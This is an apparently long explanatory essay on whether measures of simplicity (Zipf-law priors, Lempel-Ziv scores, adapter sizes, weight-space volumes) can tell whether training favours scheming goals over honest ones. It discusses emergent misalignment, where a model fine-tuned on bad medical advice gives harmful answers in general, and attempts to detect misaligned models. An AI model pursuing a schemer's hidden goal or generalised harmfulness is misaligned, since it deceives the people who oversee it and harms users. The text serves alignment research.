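Valle Pérez and colleagues did this for a small fully connected network, in which each unit receives signals from every unit in the previous layer. It had seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. The units were ReLUs, which pass on their total if it is positive and output zero otherwise. Seven yes-or-no inputs can be combined in 128 ways, and a function gives a yes or no for each combination, so there are 2^128 functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38. If a random network were equally likely to compute any of them, ten billion random networks would almost certainly compute ten billion different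 functions.

In fact some functions came up again and again. When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions from most to least common, the frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, under which probability is inversely proportional to rank r:

P(r) = 1 / (r × 128 ln 2) ≈ 1 / (89r).

By this formula the most common function takes up about 1% of the weight settings, and the hundredth about 0.01%. Normal and uniform distributions of the weights, with several different spreads, gave almost the same curve. All the common functions were also simple, as the Levin-type bound requires. In these experiments the bound takes the form

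P(f) ≤ 2^(-aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b depend on the network and on the stand-in.

If Zipf's law holds for every function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, but sampling can check only the most probable functions. By this law, a function that turns up once in ten billion networks ranks at about a hundred million, and nearly all of the 3.4 × 10^38 functions rank lower. It would take about 10^18 random networks to see a function with probability near 2^-60 once, so sampling couldn't measure a five-bit difference between two such functions. An agent that competently pursues a goal would be far rarer than these functions among random networks.

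### A compression algorithm as the reference

The usual stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity is Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from a method of compressing files. The algorithm reads a string from left to right and splits it into words, starting a new word whenever it meets a sequence it hasn't seen before. A repetitive string needs few words and a random one needs many. For a list of 128 answers, the score is

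K_LZ = 7 × (words reading forwards + words reading backwards) / 2,

except that a list of identical answers scores 7. The factor of 7 is log2 128, and it makes a typical random function score roughly 128 bits.

This measure is coarse. The scores go up in steps of 3.5 bits, so no two functions can differ by exactly five bits, and the 2^128 functions share a few dozen possible scores. The score also depends on the order of the inputs, though Valle Pérez and colleagues say the effect is negligible for simple orderings.

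A compression algorithm detects only certain kinds of pattern, so the choice of algorithm affects the measured complexity, much as the choice of reference machine does. Lempel-Ziv would assign the digits of π the high complexity of a random sequence, although a short program generates them. Valle Pérez and colleagues tried four other measures, including the size of the shortest logical formula and how often changing one input changes the answer. The measures correlated with each other and with probability, but they differed in which regularities they detected.

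*Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard's doctoral thesis (2025), gives an example of two measures that disagree. One is Lempel-Ziv, and the other writes a function as an OR of ANDs and counts how many times the formula mentions an input. A list of answers that repeats 0100 needs only two mentions, because the answer is yes exactly when the second-to-last input is 0 and the last is 1. A list that repeats 01001 has no comparably short formula, because a pattern of five answers doesn't line up with inputs numbered in binary. Lempel-Ziv treats both lists as a short pattern with many repeats.

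The parity function, which is true when an odd number of inputs are true, is an even clearer case. It takes one short line of Python, and its Lempel-Ziv score is well below that of a random function. Yet with seven inputs, its OR-of-ANDs formula needs 448 mentions of its inputs, more than any other function. Mingard studied a network built to match such formulas, with weights of -1, 0 or 1 and hidden units that each compute an AND. With four inputs, 631 of the 65,536 possible functions never appeared in 100 million random settings of the weights. Parity was one of them, and its calculated probability was about 2 × 10^-11.

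This network can do worse than guessing when it has to learn parity. If it is trained on the correct answers for the eight combinations in which the first of four inputs is 0, the smallest network that fits them computes the parity of the other three inputs and ignores the first. It gets all eight remaining combinations wrong. In Mingard's experiments, ordinary ReLU networks with continuous weights learned parity on many inputs more easily, so the two architectures differ in how easily they learn a very short program.

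The exponent a also depends on the complexity measure. Doubling every complexity score would halve a without any change to the network. So "a = 1" has a definite meaning only on a stated scale, such as the Lempel-Ziv scale on which a random function of seven inputs scores about 128.

### Ordered and chaotic networks

With ReLUs, the spread of the weights made little difference to the curve. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) replaced the ReLUs with tanh units, which map their total to a value between -1 and 1. Their network again had seven inputs, but it had ten hidden layers of 40 units each. They varied the spread of the weights, σ_w, from 1 to 8 and drew 100 million random networks at each setting.

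At small scales such a network is in an ordered regime, where similar inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers. At large scales it is in a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. If probabilities follow 2^(-aK(f)), a complexity difference of d bits gives odds of 2^(ad) to 1 in favour of the simpler function. Mingard's thesis puts a at 1 in the ordered regime and below 1 in the chaotic regime.

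| Exponent a | Odds for a 10-bit difference | Odds for a 50-bit difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 to 1 | about 10^15 to 1 |
| 0.7 | 128 to 1 | about 3 × 10^10 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 32 to 1 | about 3 × 10^7 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2 to 1 | 32 to 1 |

The exponent a plays the same role here as the weight w in the disagreement between Hubinger and Carlsmith. A measured value near 1 somewhat supports Hubinger's assumption that w = 1, but only for small random networks and Lempel-Ziv scores.

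A modest fall in a also has a large effect on groups of functions. There are about 1,024 times as many functions at any level of complexity as at the level ten bits below. With a = 1, each of the more complex functions is 1,024 times less probable, so the two levels have equal total probability. With a = 0.5, each is only 32 times less probable, so the more complex level is 32 times as probable in total. Mingard and colleagues observed this kind of shift. At σ_w = 1, random networks were about equally likely to produce functions at every level of complexity, but at σ_w = 8 most of the functions they produced were complex.

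The chaotic network still strongly favoured individual simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimated that at σ_w = 8 the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. If the probability falls steadily from the simplest functions, at 7 bits, to typical ones, at about 128 bits, then a is very roughly 0.7.

The difference persisted after training. Mingard and colleagues gave each network 64 of the 128 answers, trained it until it got those 64 right, and repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for several target functions. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such set of answers. Networks with σ_w = 1 most often learned a function simpler than the target, while those with σ_w = 8 typically learned a more complex one and made more mistakes on simple targets.

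In a related experiment with 100 training answers, none of the 10,000 samples at σ_w = 1 scored much above 70, and none of the 10,000 at σ_w = 8 scored much below 70. The two networks had the same layers, units and task. Changing only the scale of their starting weights made them fit the same answers with functions of quite different complexity.

Probably nobody would deploy the chaotic network, because it generalises badly, and this is a good reason to expect practical networks to have similar exponents. Mingard's thesis supports this with a theorem about ideal learners whose probabilities fall as 1/r^α. If α is below 1, a learner that trains on a fixed fraction of the inputs keeps making errors on unseen ones, however large the problem grows. If α is well above 1, it fails to learn many possible targets. Developers who discard networks that learn badly will therefore tend to keep those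 with α near 1. But this selection needn't favour either of two goals that agree throughout training, because both can come from networks that generalise well on ordinary tests.

### Depth, width and other choices

Adding layers can push a network towards simpler or more complex functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared ReLU networks with zero, one, two, five and eight hidden layers. Going from zero to two produced more complex functions, probably because the network could now compute functions it couldn't before. Beyond two, extra layers shifted the distribution towards simpler functions. Extra layers make tanh networks with large weights more chaotic, and Mingard's thesis shows that all functions become equally probable in the limit of infinite depth. V_A is then the same for every function, so no goal is simpler than any other.

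*Neural Redshift* (2024) looked at individual components, measuring a function's complexity by its frequencies, its expansion into polynomials, and how well its outputs compress. Its tests show that the bias towards simple functions is not universal but depends on common components such as ReLUs, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalisation (which rescales the signals within a layer). Of the units it tested, only ReLUs kept the bias at any depth and any size of weights. With other units, adjusting the weights could strengthen or weaken the bias, and building the network from waves of different frequencies removed it altogether.

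They used this control to help networks learn more complex functions, such as arithmetic with remainders, and to reduce shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy feature that happens to fit the training data. The agent that ran to the wall instead of the coin made a similar mistake. If changing a network's components can change which feature it learns from the same data, a claim that one goal is simpler has to specify the components. *Neural Redshift* also found that networks with the same overall complexity could produce visibly different kinds of function, a difference that a single number can't capture.

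Width seems to matter less in ordinary networks. Mingard found that fully connected networks with 16 and 1,024 units per layer both followed Zipf's law when labelling pictures of clothes. The published version of the tanh study, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, reports that calculations for infinitely wide networks closely matched the results of training its much smaller network. But width matters a great deal in Mingard's OR-of-ANDs network, because each additional hidden unit can only make more answers true (or, in half of the settings, false). When that network is very wide, nearly all weight settings therefore produce constant functions.

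The inputs can matter as much as the network. Mingard tested a perceptron, a network with no hidden layers, on all combinations of seven or eight yes-or-no inputs. The probabilities of the functions fell more slowly than Zipf's law predicts, with α at about 0.83. At that value, the most probable function is about 315 times as probable as the 1,024th, compared with 1,024 times under Zipf's law. On pictures of clothes, a perceptron did follow Zipf's law.

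These experiments don't need a numerical tolerance, because they reduce each output to yes or no, or to one of a few classes. That works for labelling pictures, but it wouldn't be enough for an agent whose goal shows up only over a long series of actions.

### The same curve in a different order

Mingard found curves close to Zipf's law for many architectures. Besides fully connected networks, these included convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, and ResNets, convolutional networks with residual connections. He also tested a transformer and an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory, on film reviews. *Neural Redshift* also found that transformers with random weights produce sequences of low complexity.

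But Zipf's law gives only the probability at each rank, and any function could hold any rank. Two architectures can follow exactly the same curve while one ranks a function first and the other ranks it millionth. Mingard's thesis shows that the universal prior also follows Zipf's law in the long run, so universal priors built on LISP and Python could share that curve and still rank two strings in opposite orders.

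To check the order, Mingard compared a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a ResNet on 20 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection. There are 2^20 (about a million) ways to sort 20 photographs into two classes, so 100 million random networks of each kind were enough to see most of them. He also took two separate samples from each architecture to measure how much the ranks varied by chance. The ranks differed far more between architectures than between two samples from the same architecture.

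Under Zipf's law, we can convert such differences into bits. A function that moves from rank 100 on one architecture to rank 3,200 on another becomes 32 times less probable, so its V_A rises by five bits. If a second function moves from rank 3,200 to rank 100, the difference between their V_A values changes by ten bits, and the odds shift from 32 to 1 in favor of the first function to 32 to 1 in favor of the second.

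We should expect some disagreement of this kind. In an article for the University of Oxford, the physicist Ard Louis, who worked on both seven-input studies, writes that their results are too broad to explain why some architectures outperform others on particular data. He suggests that many of the additional biases come from matching the symmetries of the data. For example, a convolutional network tends to treat an object much the same wherever it appears in the picture, while a fully connected network does not. In the game with the coin and the wall, this could make an object easier to recognise than a position, but nobody has measured it.

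Mingard concludes that no single complexity ranking applies to all learning systems, and compares architectures to universal machines that assign different complexities to the same string. The comparison slightly overstates how closely architectures must agree, because the invariance theorem, which limits the disagreement between any two universal machines to a constant, doesn't cover finite networks.

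In these experiments, whether architectures agree depends on how far apart the functions are in complexity. A constant function and a list of 128 coin flips differ by more than 100 bits on the Lempel-Ziv scale, and all the usual architectures rank their probabilities in the same order, as does even the chaotic network at σ_w = 8. The best direct test for functions only a few bits apart is Mingard's comparison of rankings, in which the architectures disagreed. That test used pictures, so it doesn't show whether a transformer and an LSTM would rank particular functions of a text in the same order. Similar curves for the two don't show this either, just as a high rank correlation between small Turing machines is little evidence of how they order close pairs of strings.

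### Does training follow the random network?

Even if two architectures agreed exactly, P(f) would predict goals only to the extent that training follows it. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this for individual functions. They gave their network 118 of the 128 answers, which left 2^10, or 1,024, functions that fit. For each function, they compared its probability under random weights with how often training found it, averaged over many training sets. Ordinary gradient descent couldn't reach zero errors on this task, so they used two variants of it.

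The probabilities agreed closely, with some scatter, but the agreement depended on the weight scale. Valle Pérez and colleagues had to choose this scale because they calculated the random-weight probabilities with an approximation for very wide networks. The match was good with a scale of 10 and significantly worse with a scale of 1. The spread of the weights had barely affected the curve of probability against rank, but it did affect the match for individual functions.

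Mingard and colleagues made a coarser prediction of the learned function's complexity. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs has about a (1 - ε)^m chance of fitting m randomly chosen training answers. If it is wrong on 10% of inputs, it fits 64 training answers about once in 850 tries. For each level of complexity, they averaged this chance over the few functions closest to the target and multiplied it by the total probability of that level in random networks. The predictions captured the main trends in the trained networks for three target functions, three training set sizes, and both the ordered and the chaotic network.

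This is good evidence that random networks predict roughly how complex a learned function will be. It is weaker evidence about pairs of functions with similar complexity, because the prediction is the same for all functions with the same Lempel-Ziv score. Two goals could have the same score, and training could still be 32 times more likely to produce one than the other.

The training method, including the strength of weight decay, can also change the odds between two functions, even when the architecture and the starting weights stay the same. In Mingard's OR-of-ANDs network, weight decay pushed training further towards functions with short formulas. It greatly improved predictions for simple targets, especially with few training examples, and made little difference for complex ones.

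The thesis also finds that training resembles random sampling mainly in very wide networks. The resemblance breaks down when a network learns features, meaning that it changes how it represents its inputs instead of only reweighting the features it started with. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* suggests that much recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser introduces, beyond the simplicity bias of random weights. In such a model, training could reverse the architecture's small initial preference for one goal over another.

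## Is an already trained network a better reference machine than an untrained one?

A language model starts as a network with random weights and acquires most of its concepts during pretraining, when it learns to predict an enormous amount of text. Reinforcement learning and other further training start from the pretrained weights. Worries about schemers mostly concern this later training, when the network already represents honesty, reward and gold coins. A network with random weights has none of these concepts, so the share of random networks that pursue a goal may be a poor measure of how easily a pretrained network would adopt it.

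### What a goal costs once the concepts are there

If W is the pretrained weights and g is a goal, the natural measure is the conditional complexity K_U(g|W). If W already contains the concept of honesty, a program for a goal that involves honesty can point to that concept instead of defining it. Carlsmith's 50-bit limit on pointers is an estimate of this kind, and W is one possible choice of what Ebtekar and colleagues call an information vantage point.

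This definition still contains U and its translation constant. The shortest program may also have nothing to do with training. For example, it could run the network on a question and copy the answer, which gradient descent cannot do.

A more practical approach uses the network itself as the machine. The program is then a change Δ to the weights, and running it means computing F(W + Δ), where F is the parameter-function map. The empty program, Δ = 0, gives the pretrained model. The cost of a goal could be the size of the smallest Δ that makes the network pursue it, or the fewest adjustable numbers from which one can build such a Δ. It could also be a volume,

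V_W(g) = -log2 P(F(W + Δ) pursues g),

where Δ is random. We no longer have to choose between LISP and Python, but the volume needs a distribution for Δ, and there is no obvious one. Developers draw an untrained network's weights at random, but the pretrained weights are a single point, and nobody adds a random change to them before further training begins.

Another option is to count the bits that training adds to the weights. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) does this with an imaginary message. Alice has trained a model on labelled examples. Bob has the same starting weights, training algorithm and inputs, but not the labels. Alice sends the first label in a code that gives shorter words to labels the current model rates as more probable. Both then update their copies of the model, and she sends the next label. After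 the last label, Bob can reproduce Alice's trained model, although she sent no weights. The length of her message plus that of a short fixed program is therefore an upper bound on the complexity of the trained weights given everything Bob started with.

Part of the message is noise that no model could have predicted. To remove it, Donoway and colleagues subtract what the trained model would still need for the same number of new examples:

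EDL = (ℓ_1 + ... + ℓ_n) - n × L_test.

Here ℓ_i is the number of bits for label i, and L_test is the trained model's average number of bits per new label. The result, the excess description length, is close to zero for random labels because they contain nothing general to learn. It can also be small when training only brings out an ability the model already had.

This measure is too imprecise to detect a gap of a few bits. With 10,000 examples, an error of 0.001 bits in L_test changes the total by 10 bits, and the total also varies with the order of the examples. More fundamentally, the measure describes a training run, not a goal. If two goals imply the same labels, they give the same message, so its length can't favour either goal.

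### How many numbers does a new behaviour take?

To change a model using little compute, researchers often train an adapter, a small set of new parameters, while keeping the pretrained weights fixed. The most common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a layer's weights. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the thinnest version, called rank 1, has 2,000 parameters instead of a million.

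In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further. They built their adapter from fixed random matrices and directions taken from the pretrained weights, and trained only the strength of each random matrix. Many layers can share the same strengths, so the adapter can have as few parameters as one likes. With 13 parameters, which take 208 bits at 16 bits each, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba, from 76% to 91% on a set of mathematical word problems.

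This fits Carlsmith's expectation that a goal adds few bits once the network has the concepts. Solving word problems is a complicated behaviour, though not a goal in his sense, and 208 bits is only about four times his limit for a pointer. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the weights and that only the style had to change, for example towards longer answers.

The figure is only an upper bound, and it depends on the search method. Supervised training, in which the model imitates worked solutions, reached only 83% with 13 parameters, although a setting that scores 91% evidently exists.

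Counting parameters is also too coarse for small gaps, since each one adds 16 bits, and it isn't clear that 16 is the right number. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured how much information adapters hold by training them to memorise random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens (the units of text a model reads) drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained exactly 704 bits. On a small model, LoRA adapters stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per parameter, compared with nearly 4 when every weight could change. The amount also depended on where the adapter was placed. Two adapters each had about 37,000 parameters, but the one on the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, stored 2.03 bits per parameter, while the one on the layers that process each position separately stored 3.06.

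Nobody has checked whether the range of 2 to 3.4 bits per parameter applies to Morris and colleagues' adapter. If it does, the adapter's 13 parameters would hold 26 to 44 bits, so the conversion from parameters to bits would be uncertain by 18 bits before anyone had compared two goals.

Tan and colleagues found that once training could also adjust the overall scale of the outputs, an adapter on a frozen network with random weights stored slightly more information than the same adapter on a pretrained one. So although pretraining seems to let particular behaviours be specified in fewer bits, depending on what the network has learned, it doesn't do this for every change.

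### A narrow disposition and a general one

The closest thing to a measured comparison between two goals comes from research on emergent misalignment, the tendency of a language model to become harmful in general after training on harmful examples from one narrow area. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with rank-1 adapters on just nine layers. The same researchers ran related experiments in 2025 to find out why it happens.

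Researchers trained a 48-layer chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. These examples fit both a narrow disposition, to give bad advice about medicine and behave normally otherwise, and a general one, to give harmful answers about anything. Ordinary training produced the general one. The model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. To get the narrow one, the researchers had to add a penalty for changing the model's answers outside medicine. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

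They trained both dispositions with three kinds of adapter: LoRA of rank 1, LoRA of rank 32, and a steering vector (a fixed list of numbers added to a layer's activations). They then rescaled each trained adapter to a range of sizes and measured its error on the medical training data. The narrow solution usually reached its lowest error at a larger size than the general solution did, and the general solution's lowest error was lower.

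To test stability, they replaced each adapter x with

x' = √(1 - ε²) x + ε y,

where y is random noise at right angles to x. For every amount of noise ε, the error of the narrow solution rose faster. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model turned into the general one.

The ranking was the same for all three adapters, but the researchers put every adapter on layer 24, so we don't know whether it holds at other layers. Other work gives some support. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tried 29 learning schedules on one model and one domain, and none produced better general behaviour with a similar or lower training error. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* found that training on different harmful datasets changes the weights in similar directions, as one would expect if pretraining had already made general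 harmfulness easy to reach. The percentages are rough, since *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that the usual test gives substantially different results with longer prompts.

These experiments are still not a clean test of the simplicity argument, because it compares goals that fit the training data equally well, and here the general solution fitted better. One suggested explanation is that the narrow model must first detect whether a question is medical. If it occasionally fails to, it gives the expected bad answer a very low probability, which greatly increases the error as it is usually measured.

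The sizes don't translate into bits without a further assumption, either. Suppose that changes to the weights follow a normal distribution with spread σ around the pretrained values. A change of size |Δ| is then less probable than no change by

|Δ|² / (2σ² ln 2) bits.

If two solutions are changes of size 1 and 1.1, the gap between them is 0.15 bits when σ is 1, 15 bits when σ is 0.1, and about 1,500 bits when σ is 0.01. The smaller change is simpler whatever σ is, but the odds in its favor can be almost any size.

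Even which solution counts as simpler depends on how one measures distance from the pretrained model. The general solution changed the weights less than the narrow one did, but it changed the model's answers about twice as much, even on medical questions. Someone who measured distance by the model's outputs would conclude that the narrow solution was simpler. That would be a reasonable choice, because some reinforcement learning methods penalise this kind of change in the outputs.

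### Volumes around the pretrained weights

If a behaviour is common near the pretrained weights, we can measure its volume by trying random changes. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, define the solution density as

δ(m) = P(s(W + Δ) ≥ s(W) + m),

where s is the score on some task, m is the required improvement, and Δ is normally distributed noise with a spread of 0.001 in each weight. The quantity -log2 δ(m) is then V_W for the behaviour "scores at least m better". In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the density rose with the size of the model. For some tasks most random changes improved the score, so the improvement cost less than one bit. When Gan and Isola used random guessing on networks without pretraining, performance stayed near zero.

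Sampling of this kind can measure a gap of a few bits. If 320 out of 1,000 random changes produced one behaviour and 10 produced another, the gap would be five bits, with an uncertainty of about half a bit. But a 20-bit behaviour would turn up only about once in a million tries, and a 50-bit behaviour would in practice never turn up.

But a better score isn't a goal, and it can have shallow causes. When Gan and Isola combined the best random changes to a three-billion-parameter model, 12.3 percentage points of the gain on word problems came from answers that had been wrong before, and another 19 came from answers that had been right but in the wrong format.

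Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, obtained similar gains without changing any weights. They added a fixed random bias toward some tokens to the model's output scores, kept the biases that worked best on a small set of examples, and combined the resulting versions' answers by vote. On one mathematics test this raised a model's score from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for random changes to all the weights. They don't rule out that the surrounding weights contain specialised models, but the gains don't require them. A volume of weights around W could therefore include many networks that differ only in which words they tend to produce. Measuring the volume of a goal would require a test that distinguishes networks with that goal from networks with such differences in word choice.

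Behaviours too rare to sample need a different method. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose start at a trained network's weights, move away in a random direction, and find how far they can go before the network's predictions change by more than a chosen tolerance. They repeat this in many directions and use the distances to calculate the volume of the region within that tolerance. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they estimate that random starting weights would land in this region with probability 1 in 10^360,000,000, which is equivalent to about 1.2 billion bits.

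They measured this volume under the distribution of untrained weights, but one could also centre the distribution on W. That would not make the measurement more precise, because the volume grows roughly as the distance to the power n, where n is the number of weights. With 31 million weights, a 1% error in the distance changes the result by about 445,000 bits. Getting within five bits would require knowing the distance to about one part in nine million.

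The actual errors are probably much larger. The samples for a single network differ by thousands or millions of orders of magnitude, and the estimate almost equals the largest of them. In a region shaped like a pancake, for example, most random directions reach the edge quickly, and the few long ones account for most of the volume. The method therefore almost always underestimates the volume, and Scherlis and Belrose treat the result as a lower bound. Choosing directions more cleverly raised the bound, but they don't know how far it still is from the true volume. As with program lengths, the difference between two such bounds can have the wrong sign.

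The choice of tolerance adds another uncertainty. For Pythia, halving the tolerance would add about n/2 bits, or 15 million. The extra bits would cancel in a comparison between two networks only if both volumes shrank at almost exactly the same rate.

The difficulty comes from the number of weights, so a small adapter would help. With 13 parameters, a 1% error in distance changes the volume by only about 0.2 bits. If such an adapter can express both goals, one could in principle compare them to within a few bits. The result would apply to that adapter, and another set of random matrices might give a different answer.

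Volume has already done poorly in a test involving goals. EleutherAI, the research group behind the Pythia estimate, applied it to models deliberately trained to be either aligned or misaligned. Adding noise to the activations separated the two kinds well. The group expected adding noise to the weights to separate them too, because misaligned models would change more and so have smaller volumes. Misaligned models instead changed slightly less on average, and volume was a mediocre predictor of misalignment, whether a smaller or a larger volume was taken as the sign of it. In a separate study of small networks learning arithmetic with remainders, EleutherAI found that two architectures with similar volumes differed in how often they learned the general rule. The group has no current plans to continue this research.

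### A language model as the prior

In a brief aside that they refer to as science fiction, Bauwens and colleagues suggest a more direct use of trained networks. A language model gives every text x a probability p(x), so -log2 p(x) could stand in for the complexity of x when deciding whether an event is too remarkable to attribute to chance. The training data would act as the condition y in K_U(x|y). They consider this an advantage, because an event that someone had predicted should count as simpler. They caution that people would have to agree on which of many competing models to use, and on its training data.

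To compare two goals using a trained network, we could write each as a sentence and compute the probability the network assigns to it. The result would be exact to a tiny fraction of a bit, but it would depend on how we worded the goals. "Collect gold coins" and "gather coins made of gold" describe the same goal and would get different probabilities. The probabilities also reflect how likely people are to write a sentence rather than how easily training makes a network pursue what it describes, so a goal that people often write about would look simple even if training rarely produced it.

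The choice of model can change the number of bits considerably. Before training their adapters, Tan and colleagues measured how many bits existing models assign to sequences of 64 random tokens. Qwen2.5-0.5B assigned 1,068 on average and Pythia-70M assigned 1,958. The 890-bit difference is larger than the 747 bits between Tromp's two languages, though the two models divide text into different tokens and random text is an extreme case. Models would presumably disagree less about ordinary sentences, but if one gave each word in a ten-word sentence one and a half times the probability that another did, their totals would still differ by nearly six bits.

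### One model at one checkpoint

A pretrained network removes much of the arbitrariness of an abstract machine. It comes with its own concepts, so nobody has to decide how to encode honesty. It also settles the number of layers, the type of units and the other choices that an untrained architecture leaves open. As with an untrained architecture, everyone who applies the same procedure should get the same answer, apart from sampling error, and complexity is measured on the weights that training changes.

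However, each result applies only to one set of weights. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models need about ten times fewer trained parameters than Meta's Llama models to reach the same performance. If a behaviour takes 13 parameters in Qwen and 130 in Llama, at 16 bits each, the difference is about 1,900 bits. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, in which case the number of bits depends on the training data as well as the architecture. Within the Qwen family, larger models needed smaller changes.

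A goal's description length also changes while a single model trains, because every update produces a new W. Suppose that honesty takes 20 bits to describe and gold coins 15 at the start of reinforcement learning, and that a thousand updates later honesty takes 10 and gold coins 12. Gold coins are five bits simpler at the first checkpoint, but honesty is two bits simpler at the second. The relevant checkpoint is the one just before the network starts to pursue either goal, but nobody knows beforehand when that will be.

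Developers could still use such measurements after pretraining to estimate how complex several goals are relative to the pretrained network, then adjust the next round of training. To do this for a schemer's goal, they would need a reliable way to recognise a network that pursues it, perhaps by training one on purpose. For a model that doesn't exist yet, they would have to assume that the goals' complexity relative to it would be similar to their complexity relative to current models.

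Coarse simplicity rankings may carry over from one trained network to another. Emergent misalignment appears in many model families and sizes and with many kinds of harmful data, so the general disposition probably takes few bits to specify in most current language models. But the researchers who compared it with the narrow disposition had not expected models to generalise so broadly, and they found out which was simpler only by training both.
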